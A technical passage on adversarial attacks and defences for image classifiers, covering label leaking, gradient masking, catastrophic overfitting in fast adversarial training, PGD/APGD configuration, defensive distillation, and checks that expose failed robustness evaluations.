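A perfect attack could never raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. At a budget of 8/255, FGSM changed the classification of at least 12.1% of the 50,000 test images (about 6,050) from wrong to right.

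FGSM misleads on models trained against it because its formula contains the true label. In the earlier logistic regression example, FGSM moves each pixel in one direction if the true class is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, so anyone who knew the weights could infer the label from the change. A linear model cannot exploit this pattern, because the pattern always pushes its score towards the wrong class, but a deep network can learn to detect it. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They found that it disappeared under iterative attacks, presumably because those attacks make more varied changes that are harder to recognise.

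A label counts as leaked if the model classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack uses the true label, but misclassifies it when the attack does not. By this count, the adversarially trained MNIST network from Goodfellow's 2014 paper leaked 79 labels in 10,000 test images at a budget of 0.3. The attack caused far more than 79 errors, which explains why the leaking had gone unnoticed.

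For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the label the model predicts instead of the true one. This removes impossible results but leaves most of the false reassurance, because the two labels are the same for images the model already classifies correctly, so the attack on those images doesn't change. The FGSM-trained network classified 88.7% of images correctly under attack at 8/255. At most 23.4 percentage points of that can come from images it got wrong before the attack, so its accuracy would still be at least 65.3% if the attack used the predicted label.

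Adversarial training worked badly when the attack used the predicted label. In a separate comparison, a network trained this way had 40.9% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, compared with 37.9% for one with no adversarial training. Training with steps towards a random label or the least likely label gave about 76%, so Kurakin and colleagues used the least likely label in their main experiments.

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, dispute that the true label is the cause. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with single steps towards the least likely label, which don't use the true label. The network still scored 95.2% under FGSM at 16/255, higher than its 92.3% on unaltered images, but only 9.2% under BIM at 4/255.

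Na and colleagues argue that single-step training makes the loss surface curve. On a smaller network trained the same way, they found that the correlation between the gradient at the original image and the gradient at the FGSM image became slightly negative at budgets between about 1/255 and 3/255. Where it is negative, going further in FGSM's direction lowers the loss, so a larger budget makes the attack weaker. This accounts well for accuracy that rises with the budget. For accuracy to exceed its value on clean images, the loss would also have to fall below its starting value on many misclassified images, which Na and colleagues do not show directly.

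The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Na's test attack, FGSM, used the true label. Under a single step towards the least likely label, the same network scored 90.7% at 16/255, slightly below its clean accuracy. The true label therefore seems to matter in the test attack but not to be needed in training. Kurakin's data also support this. The network trained on random target labels had an FGSM accuracy of 73.0% at 2/255, but at 8/255 it scored 76.5%, about equal to its clean accuracy of 76.4%.

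### High accuracy against one step, almost none against many

Avoiding the true label did not make Kurakin's networks robust. Their main network, which had 77.6% accuracy on unaltered images, looked almost immune to the attack it had trained on. The iterative version of that attack broke it nearly as thoroughly as it broke the undefended network:

| Attack and network | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
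|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step to least likely label, trained network | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative to least likely label, trained network | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Iterative to least likely label, undefended network | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Untargeted BIM, trained network | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |
| Untargeted BIM, undefended network | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

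At 8/255, adversarial training raised accuracy by 47 percentage points under the single-step attack but by only 1.2 under its iterative version. Under untargeted BIM, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the undefended one at every budget. Kurakin and colleagues reported these results and also tried training on iterative adversarial images, but it did not help. They still recommended single-step adversarial training as the most secure defence then known, partly because iterative adversarial images made on one network seldom fooled another.

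### Why training settles on misleading gradients

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain the failure by looking at what single-step training really optimises. It replaces the maximum in the training objective with the loss on the FGSM image:

minimise the average of L(x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)), y)

In FGSM training, the network's weights determine both how it classifies the attacked image and the gradient used to create that image. Training can therefore bring the training loss close to zero in either of two ways. The network can learn to classify every image within the budget correctly, or its loss surface can curve so sharply near each training image that FGSM picks a harmless direction. A large network is flexible enough to do either.

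This argument shows that a bad solution exists, but not that training leads to it. The evidence that it does comes from measurements on Kurakin's network. Tramèr and colleagues compared the losses from a single-step and an iterative attack on 1,000 images. The single step reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and only 7% on the adversarially trained one. (They write that the step gets "within 19%" of the optimum, but the fall to 7% makes sense only if both figures are ratios.) The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

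The trained network's gradients were larger than the ordinary network's, with an average norm of 0.17 compared with 0.10, but they pointed in less useful directions. This is one form of gradient masking, in which gradients misdirect an attack although adversarial images exist nearby. Images made from these gradients also caused fewer errors in other, undefended networks. The images themselves had therefore become weaker, which counts against the simpler explanation that the trained network had merely adapted to FGSM images.

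### A random step before FGSM

If the loss is badly bent only close to the original image, an attacker can move away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Add α or −α to each pixel value at random, with α smaller than ε, to get x′.
2. Compute the gradient at x′.
3. Move every pixel value by ε − α in the direction of the gradient's sign.

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′, y))

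The randomised attack stays within ε of the original image and still needs only one gradient. If the loss is linear within the budget, the random step doesn't change it on average, and the gradient step raises it by (ε − α)‖g‖₁. With α = ε/2, the value they used, that is half the increase FGSM produces. So if the randomised attack does better than FGSM, the gradient at the original image must be a poor predictor of how the loss changes within the budget.

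The table shows error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images at a budget of 16/256. All attacks target the least likely label, but any wrong label counts as an error.

| Network | Unaltered | One step | Random step, then one step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
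| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

On the adversarially trained Inception v3, the random step raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. It also beat an iterative attack with two gradient steps, so a random first step was more useful than a gradient step. The random step helped a little on the ordinary networks too, so their loss must also be somewhat irregular near the images.

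On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues trained five architectures on FGSM at a budget of 0.3, using the predicted label so that the true label could not leak. The random step raised the error rate on four of them, from 2.2% to 14.8%, from 3.7% to 17.1%, from 25.5% to 47.5% and from 4.3% to 40.6%. On the fifth, which randomly dropped some input pixels during training, the rate went from 11.6% to 11.1%. The network with the largest increase was identical to the fifth except that it did not drop input pixels. Random dropping probably makes the training images more varied, but it helped the other architectures only slightly.

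Adding a random step can expose this kind of masking with little computation, but passing the test is weak evidence of robustness. When Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on the randomised attack, it reached more than 90% accuracy under that attack but 18.0% under 20-step PGD. Their preferred remedy was to generate some of the training perturbations on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the new network cannot influence. This partly restored the usefulness of the new network's gradients and made it more robust to adversarial images generated on other models, but left it about as vulnerable to iterative white-box attacks as before.

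Better optimisation can widen the gap between a model's accuracy under single-step and iterative attacks. Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020), in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, re-examined a single-step defence that its developers had reported to resist iterative attacks. With the original learning rate, its accuracy on MNIST was 96.4% under FGSM and 54.8% under 30-step PGD. With a lower rate, which should let training fit its objective more closely, accuracy rose to 98.0% under FGSM but fell to 1.2% under PGD. The original result had depended on training that stopped before reaching a solution that resists FGSM but not PGD.

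### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training does not always fail. Wong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255 and changed only the starting point and step size of the training attack. They tested the networks with 50-step PGD and ten random starts.

| Training attack | Unaltered | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
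| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Wong and colleagues use the same random start as PGD. With Tramèr's start and α = ε/2, the attack always leaves a pixel either unchanged or changed by the full budget. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, they ran each kind of training ten times. Accuracy under PGD averaged 35% with Tramèr's start, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, and 86% with theirs, with a standard deviation below one.

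This robustness is real, at least on small MNIST networks. An exact verification method proved 96.8% of test images safe at a budget of 0.1 on an FGSM-trained network and 96.7% on a PGD-trained one.

The failed CIFAR-10 runs gained robustness for many epochs and then lost all of it within one or two, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. They recommend running five-step PGD on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopping training when accuracy suddenly drops. With early stopping, the first network in the table had 38.9% accuracy under PGD, but its clean accuracy was only 71.1%.

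Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one such collapse on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who measured only FGSM accuracy would have seen what looked like a sudden, large gain in robustness. Until then, FGSM had been a good attack on this network, and the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM.

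They traced the change with a measure they call gradient alignment:

average of cos(∇L(x, y), ∇L(x + η, y)), with each ηᵢ drawn uniformly between −ε and ε

Gradient alignment equals 1 if the gradient has the same direction throughout the budget, and FGSM then finds the best change. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the margin's gradient is (−1, −0.1) at the original image and (−0.5, 0.4) after both pixels rise by 0.05, so the cosine between them is 0.71. On the CIFAR-10 network, alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so after the collapse the gradient at the original image carried almost no information about the gradient nearby.

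A very small network can collapse in the same way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with a single layer of four filters, and one filter turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks. They also proved that a very wide single-layer network has an alignment of at least 0.5 before training, which helps explain why FGSM training works at first.

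### What the random start does

Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helps because the network then trains on pixel changes of many sizes, whereas plain FGSM produces only changes of exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD images after rounding every pixel change to −ε or ε. Accuracy under PGD was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so varied sizes cannot be essential.

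They argue instead that the random start helps by making the changes smaller. For a step size of α, the root mean square change per pixel is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With a random start, ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, the typical change per pixel is about 7.1/255. With α = 16/255, the setting where Wong's random start failed, it is the full 8/255, the same as for plain FGSM. Smaller changes keep FGSM closer to the region where its linear approximation holds. In a direct test of this explanation, training with plain FGSM and a step of 7/255, with no randomness, gave 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for FGSM with the full step, all with early stopping. This is convincing evidence for a budget of 8/255, though it also means that the random start only delays the problem to larger budgets.

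### How the collapse depends on budget and dataset

On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training works up to about 6/255. A random start extends this to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD is zero at 10/255. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, all the methods they tried did about equally well up to 4/255, and both kinds of FGSM training had failed by 8/255. The table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD, at the budget used in training and without early stopping. GradAlign remedies this failure by adding a penalty of λ(1 − cosine) to the training loss, using the same cosine as gradient alignment.

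| Dataset and budget | FGSM | FGSM, random start | FGSM with GradAlign | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0% | 45.1% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 33.2% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.1% | 52.1% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 38.3% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 42.1% | 41.1% | 41.4% | not reported |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30.6% | 27.8% | 30.5% | not reported |
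| ImageNet, 6/255 | 20.6% | 0.1% | 20.3% | not reported |

On ImageNet at 6/255, FGSM training with a random start collapsed after about three epochs and plain FGSM training did not, which is the opposite of what happens on CIFAR-10. Training on ImageNet took too much compute to repeat with different random seeds, so this result may be due to chance.

Two training steps are not always enough either. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, two-step PGD training gave an average accuracy of 9.9% with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some runs collapsed and others did not. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a training method is safe at a given budget.

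GradAlign prevented collapse in all these experiments but made training about three times slower than FGSM training. Its reported accuracies at large perturbation budgets are also too high. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack lowered accuracy from the reported 28.9% to 20.6%.

### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Poor gradient alignment describes the collapsed network well but does not explain why training fails to repair it. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the weights of an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%.

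Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Minimising the training loss therefore does little to move the collapsed weights back towards the robust ones, which closely fits Tramèr's argument.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the collapsed network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the collapse as overfitting to a trigger, like the planted pattern a network learns to respond to in a backdoor attack. If that is right, catastrophic overfitting is closely related to label leaking, since in both the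 network responds to the attack's pattern as well as to the picture. These explanations are compatible with Pan's, which concerns how the weights move during training.

Pan's measurements also show that a weak iterative test can miss the collapse. PGD with three steps of 2/255 left 86% accuracy on a collapsed network that ten-step PGD broke almost completely. Three such steps can move a pixel by at most 6/255 from its starting value, less than the budget of 8/255. Wong's five-step check did detect the collapses it encountered, but a developer gains little by using so few steps.

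### Current remedies and how they score

Many remedies change the noise or add a penalty. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, simplified GradAlign by comparing logits instead of gradients, which halved the training time and improved the results. They then dropped the comparison and kept only the noise, added to the image itself. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces the sign step with one derived from a different norm, so pixels with weak gradients move less. This method still collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100 at one setting.

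*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same network, data and training schedule. The table shows averages over three CIFAR-10 runs for some of these methods. N-FGSM starts from stronger noise than Wong's method, NuAT penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, and ELLE rewards a locally linear loss.

| Training method | Unaltered | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
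|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.3% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM, random start | 77.7% | 48.3% | 43.1% | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 53.1% | 47.8% | 1,941 s |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 52.9% | 48.0% | 5,612 s |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 54.6% | 50.1% | 2,937 s |
| ELLE | 77.8% | 47.2% | 32.5% | 2,943 s |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% | 7,027 s |

The best single-step methods now come within half a percentage point of PGD training with less than half the computation. Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops sharply. With the reset, no CIFAR-10 run ended in collapse and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, whereas the underlying method alone collapsed in half of its runs. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too.

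These scores are a poor measure of how often a method collapses, because Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy under ten-step PGD. Plain FGSM training scores 37.3% under AutoAttack only because the benchmark uses a network from before the collapse, and that choice of checkpoint also explains its low clean accuracy.

Choosing checkpoints by their accuracy under PGD can also favour a network whose gradients mislead PGD. ELLE's accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points over three runs, about what one run near 3% and two near 47% would produce. Under ten-step PGD, the attack used to select the checkpoint, its accuracy averaged 50.7% with a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, so the PGD results gave almost no sign that one of the three networks had probably failed.

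## Setting up an iterative attack and checking that it worked

PGD can miss adversarial images within the budget because of its settings. The user chooses the step size, loss function, and number of steps and starting points, and the code determines which image the attack returns.

### Step size and number of steps

The step size α and the number of steps T together limit how far a pixel can move. A common rule is α = 2.5ε/T, which lets a pixel move by up to 2.5ε in total. That is enough to cross the allowed range, which is 2ε wide, and come part of the way back. With ε = 8/255, the rule gives steps of 1/255 for a 20-step attack and 0.2/255 for a 100-step attack.

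The seven-step attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 used steps of 2/255, so it could move a pixel by at most 14/255. That is too little to take a pixel from one edge of the 8/255 budget to the other, a distance of 16/255. An attack with 20 steps of the same size can cover that distance, which may explain part of the fall in their network's accuracy from 50.0% with seven steps to 45.8% with 20.

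Steps can also be too large. Suppose only one pixel matters and the budget is 8 levels out of 255. The model misclassifies the image when that pixel rises by 5.5 to 7.5 levels, and the loss peaks at 6.5.

| Step size | Total change after each step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, 8, 4, 8, … | Never misclassified |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 6, 8, … | Misclassified at every second step, from the third |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 6, 7, … | Misclassified from the sixth step on |

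With steps of 4, the attack fails however long it runs. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a similar problem in real networks. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few steps at all but the smallest step sizes, which did not give better final results. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

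As a rough guide, Carlini and colleagues write that attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of one pixel level each, but they also cite a case that took a million steps.

### Random restarts

In the experiment with 100,000 random starts described earlier, Mądry and colleagues found that the runs for any one image ended at many separate maxima with very similar losses. The final images were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the changes that produced them were almost at right angles to each other. On a straight line between two of these images, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

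This suggests that restarts should add little, but on the group's robust MNIST network they clearly helped. The table shows its accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3:

| Steps | 1 starting point | 20 starting points |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

The two findings are compatible. If an image's highest losses lie close to the point where the label changes, a small difference between runs determines whether a given run succeeds, and only one of the 20 runs has to succeed.

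Adding restarts was a less efficient way to lower accuracy than adding steps, though. Going from 1 to 20 starting points took 20 times the computation and lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points, while going from 40 to 100 steps took 2.5 times the computation and lowered it by 1.1 to 1.4 points. It therefore makes sense to add steps until accuracy stops falling, and then add restarts. Carlini and colleagues report that at least 10 random starting points have proved effective.

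### Why cross-entropy gradients vanish

For the true label y, the earlier formula for the cross-entropy gradient, with probabilities p and logits z, becomes

∇L = (sum of pᵢ∇zᵢ over the wrong labels) − (1 − p_y)∇z_y

If the model gives the true label a probability close to 1, every weight in this expression is close to 0.

In the earlier example, the logits for cat, dog and horse were 2, 1 and 0, and the probability of "cat" was 0.67. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves the predicted label unchanged but lowers the probability of "dog" to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the gradient can easily round to zero after further multiplication during the backward pass.

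The sign-based attacks FGSM, BIM and PGD ignore the gradient's size, so small gradients alone do not weaken them. But if a gradient entry becomes exactly zero, its sign is also zero, and the step leaves that pixel unchanged.

Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero in a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss made PGD much more effective. This division does not change which class the model predicts for any input.

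### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was an early defence that caused the same problem by accident. It works in four steps:

1. Train a network while dividing its logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax.
2. Record the probabilities that this network gives for each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities, again dividing by T.
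4. Use the second network without the division.

To produce confident outputs despite the division, the second network learns logits about T times larger than usual, which stay large when the division is removed. At T = 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute values of the logits averaged 482 for a distilled network and 5.8 for an ordinary one. In most cases, the probabilities of the wrong labels rounded to zero, and so did the gradients.

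The defence's developers had reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it for MNIST and CIFAR-10, all the earlier attacks failed. Their own attacks, which compare logits and so bypass the softmax, got every image classified as the target label.

The distilled networks were not much harder to fool. For random targets, the mean L-infinity distance rose from 0.16 to 0.18 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it rose by about three-quarters, from 0.013 to 0.023, but stayed below the customary budget of 0.031. Carlini and Wagner describe their L-infinity attack as performing about equally well on distilled networks, which fits the MNIST result better than the CIFAR-10 one.

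The effect of temperature is also strong evidence that the defence mainly disabled attacks. On MNIST, an older attack's success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. But the mean distance that Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05).

Dividing the logits by T before computing the loss restores the gradients, after which one of the older iterative attacks can work again. FGSM still failed after this correction, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. The restored gradient may have been unreliable except very close to the image, as on the undefended networks discussed earlier.

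### Losses based on logits

The simplest alternative to cross-entropy is the margin loss:

margin loss = largest wrong logit − true logit

The margin loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Its gradient is the difference between two logit gradients, with no probability factors to shrink it. But the loss still scales with the logits, so extreme rescaling could in principle cause rounding problems here too.

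Croce and Hein remove that dependence with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = (largest wrong logit − true logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

If the logits are 2 for cat, the true label, and 1 and 0 for the other two classes, DLR is (1 − 2)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives the same value, −100/200 = −0.5. Adding the same number to every logit also leaves DLR unchanged.

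The targeted version, for a target label t, has a different denominator:

targeted DLR = (logit of t − true logit) / (largest logit − average of the third- and fourth-largest logits)

The original denominator would fail if the true label ranked first and the target third. The numerator and denominator would then have the same size, so the loss would stay at −1 and its gradient would be zero.

An evaluation should still include cross-entropy, along with at least one loss based on logits. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, 20 steps of PGD on cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 45.8%, while 30 steps on a margin loss reduced it to 46.8%. Croce and Hein also found cross-entropy the most effective loss against defences that add randomness.

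### Returning the best image instead of the last

An iterative attack can find an adversarial image and then move on to one the model classifies correctly. In the one-pixel example with steps of 2, a 20-step run ends at a change of 8 levels, where the model is right. The model misclassified nine of the earlier images, but code that returns only the last image counts the run as a failure.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports this flaw in the PGD code of four widely used Python libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. It proposes a simple test that flags an image if the attack's last version of it is classified correctly but an earlier version from the same run was not.

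Keeping the image with the highest cross-entropy loss can still discard a misclassified image. Suppose that at one step the model gives three labels probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, with the true label first. The loss is 0.92 and the prediction is correct. At another step, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.55 and 0, so the loss is only 0.80 but the prediction is wrong. The attack should therefore save any misclassified image as soon as it finds one. This takes only one extra forward pass, for the final image, because each step already runs the model on the current image.

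### APGD: halving the step when progress stalls

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) so that the user has to choose only the number of steps. It begins with a step size η of 2ε, which allows it to explore the whole budget, and reduces η when progress slows. Each update also keeps some of the previous movement:

z = Clip(xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

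At fixed checkpoints, the attack halves η if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

In a 100-step run, the attack decides whether to halve its step size η at checkpoints after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At the first checkpoint, it keeps η only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss and the best loss has improved. Otherwise, it halves η and returns to the image with the highest loss so far. At a budget of 8/255, η starts at 16/255 and reaches 1/255 after step 70 if the attack halves it at each of the first four checkpoints.

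Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist L-infinity attacks. The versions combined three step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε) with and without momentum. The table shows the average robust accuracy under APGD and under the version of PGD that most often did best:

| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
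| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered average accuracy by 4.4 to 5.5 percentage points, while replacing PGD with APGD lowered it by only 0.8 to 1.9 points. For someone who can improve only one setting, the loss is usually the better choice.

APGD beat the best of the six versions on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, on which the very large fixed step of 2ε worked best, so that step size is still worth trying when a model's gradients look suspicious.

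### Checks that expose a failed attack

Masked gradients are also called obfuscated gradients, a term that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) made well known. The causes include operations without a useful derivative, randomness inside the model, and outputs so extreme that gradients vanish. Carlini and colleagues list several results that should not occur if an attack works properly, and checking for most of them takes little extra effort.

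**An iterative attack should beat a single-step attack.** If it does worse, it has probably got stuck or has a bug. Plotting the loss at each step for one image can show which, and a smaller step size may help if the loss often falls between steps. Ten-step BIM fails this check on the vision transformer described earlier, where a randomised single step beat it.

The comparison can also expose a defence that has been tested only with single-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images. Its accuracy was 90.3% on unaltered images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under seven-step PGD. Adding a random first step to FGSM had exposed the weakness of Kurakin's ImageNet network, but it did not do so here, where accuracy was still 95.0%.

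**An attack with an unlimited distance budget should succeed 100% of the time.** If it doesn't, the search has failed. Earlier attacks on defensive distillation still failed when Carlini and Wagner counted success at any distance, while the logit-based attack raised the success rate from the originally reported 0.5% to 100%.

This check is less informative for FGSM, which can fail at every budget even on an undefended model.

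If doubling the number of steps improves the attack, the attack had not converged. The collapsed network that Pan tested kept 86% accuracy under three-step PGD and almost none under ten steps. An attack can pass this check even if its step size is wrong. In the one-pixel example with steps of 4, the attack fails after both 20 and 40 steps.

**A gradient-free attack should not outperform a gradient-based one.** An attacker who has gradients can always ignore them, so a gradient-free attack that does better is evidence that the gradient-based one needs improvement. Croce and Hein used Square Attack, which tries random changes and relies only on the model's output scores. The table shows accuracy for four of the CIFAR-10 defences they retested, with the developers' names. In the last column, an image counts as broken if any of four attacks succeeds.

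| Defence | Originally reported | Cross-entropy APGD | Targeted DLR APGD | Square Attack | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Wang and Zhang | 58.6% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 64.2% | 29.4% |

Square Attack beat both versions of APGD on the defence by Xiao and colleagues, which suggests that the defence's gradients were misleading whichever loss was used. On the next two defences, Square Attack beat only the cross-entropy version of APGD, so the cross-entropy loss was probably the problem.

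Square Attack beat cross-entropy APGD on seven of the 28 CIFAR-10 models in that L-infinity test, and targeted DLR beat Square Attack on six of those seven. The check can also miss a serious failure. The defence by Wang and Zhang passes it with cross-entropy, although its measured accuracy under that loss was about 30 percentage points too high.

If a gradient-free attack beats a gradient attack by a small margin, the gradient attack may only need more computation. On eight of nine MNIST models, Square Attack beat every gradient attack in the test, by 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points. On the MNIST model from Mądry and colleagues, for example, it reduced accuracy to 88.56%, but a much longer PGD attack run by Gowal and colleagues reduced it to 88.21%.

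**Random noise should fool the model less often than an attack does.** Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image. If any of them fools the model where the attack failed, the attack can be improved.

Some defences require a modified attack before these checks are informative. If a model first cleans the image with an operation that has no useful derivative, the attacker can run that operation normally on the forward pass and treat it as the identity function on the backward pass. This works when the cleaned image is close to the original.

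If the model adds randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over several runs at each step. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step against a randomised defence by Yang and colleagues. The defence's accuracy under this attack was 26.3%, compared with the 52.8% originally reported. Carlini and colleagues also recommend fixing the randomness to one value first, because if the attack still fails, something other than the randomness is stopping it.

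They warn that a completely ineffective defence could probably pass every check on their list. The checks can show that an attack failed, but passing them does not prove that the attack found every adversarial example.

### Stronger and cheaper attacks since 2024

Recent iterative attacks mostly save computation, because the strongest existing ones leave little room for improvement on current robust models. Xie and colleagues propose the Probability Margin Attack (PMA), which uses probabilities in place of logits:

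probability margin loss = largest wrong probability − true probability

The attack takes 100 steps, split into two stages. In the first 25 steps, it either raises the probability of the most likely wrong class or lowers that of the true class. In the remaining 75, it maximises the difference between the two. The step size falls smoothly from 2ε to nearly zero within each stage.

On the 29 leading models described earlier, accuracy under PMA was at most 0.4 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack, and PMA took about 3% of AutoAttack's running time. Combining PMA with a targeted version of APGD gave lower accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, and took about 25% of AutoAttack's running time.

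Xie and colleagues also combined PMA with 16 other attacks on the ten CIFAR-10 models. The combination brought accuracy 0.07 to 0.18 points below AutoAttack's figure on nine of them and 0.99 points below it on the tenth. So for most of these models, running many more attacks of this kind seems to add very little.

The success of a probability-based loss looks surprising, since Carlini and Wagner found that a similar loss often failed on ordinary networks. The likely reason is that robust models tend to be less confident, so their probabilities are further from 0 and 1. PMA also uses only the gradient's sign. But the gradient of its loss is

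p_y · (gradient of the cross-entropy loss) + p_max · (gradient of log p_max)

where p_max is the largest wrong probability. When the true label's probability rounds to 1 and the others round to 0, both terms vanish. PMA is therefore a good choice for models like those on the leaderboard, but a poor one to use alone on a new defence that may have very large logits.

Hou and colleagues instead reduce the computation in each step. In an ordinary ResNet-18 under attack, the values entering the 17th layer changed by 47% at the first measured step but by only 12% three steps later. Their method, Spiking-PGD, recomputes a layer only when its input changes by more than a set threshold, and otherwise reuses the previous output. Reusing an output would normally block the gradient, so the method passes an approximate gradient back through that layer.

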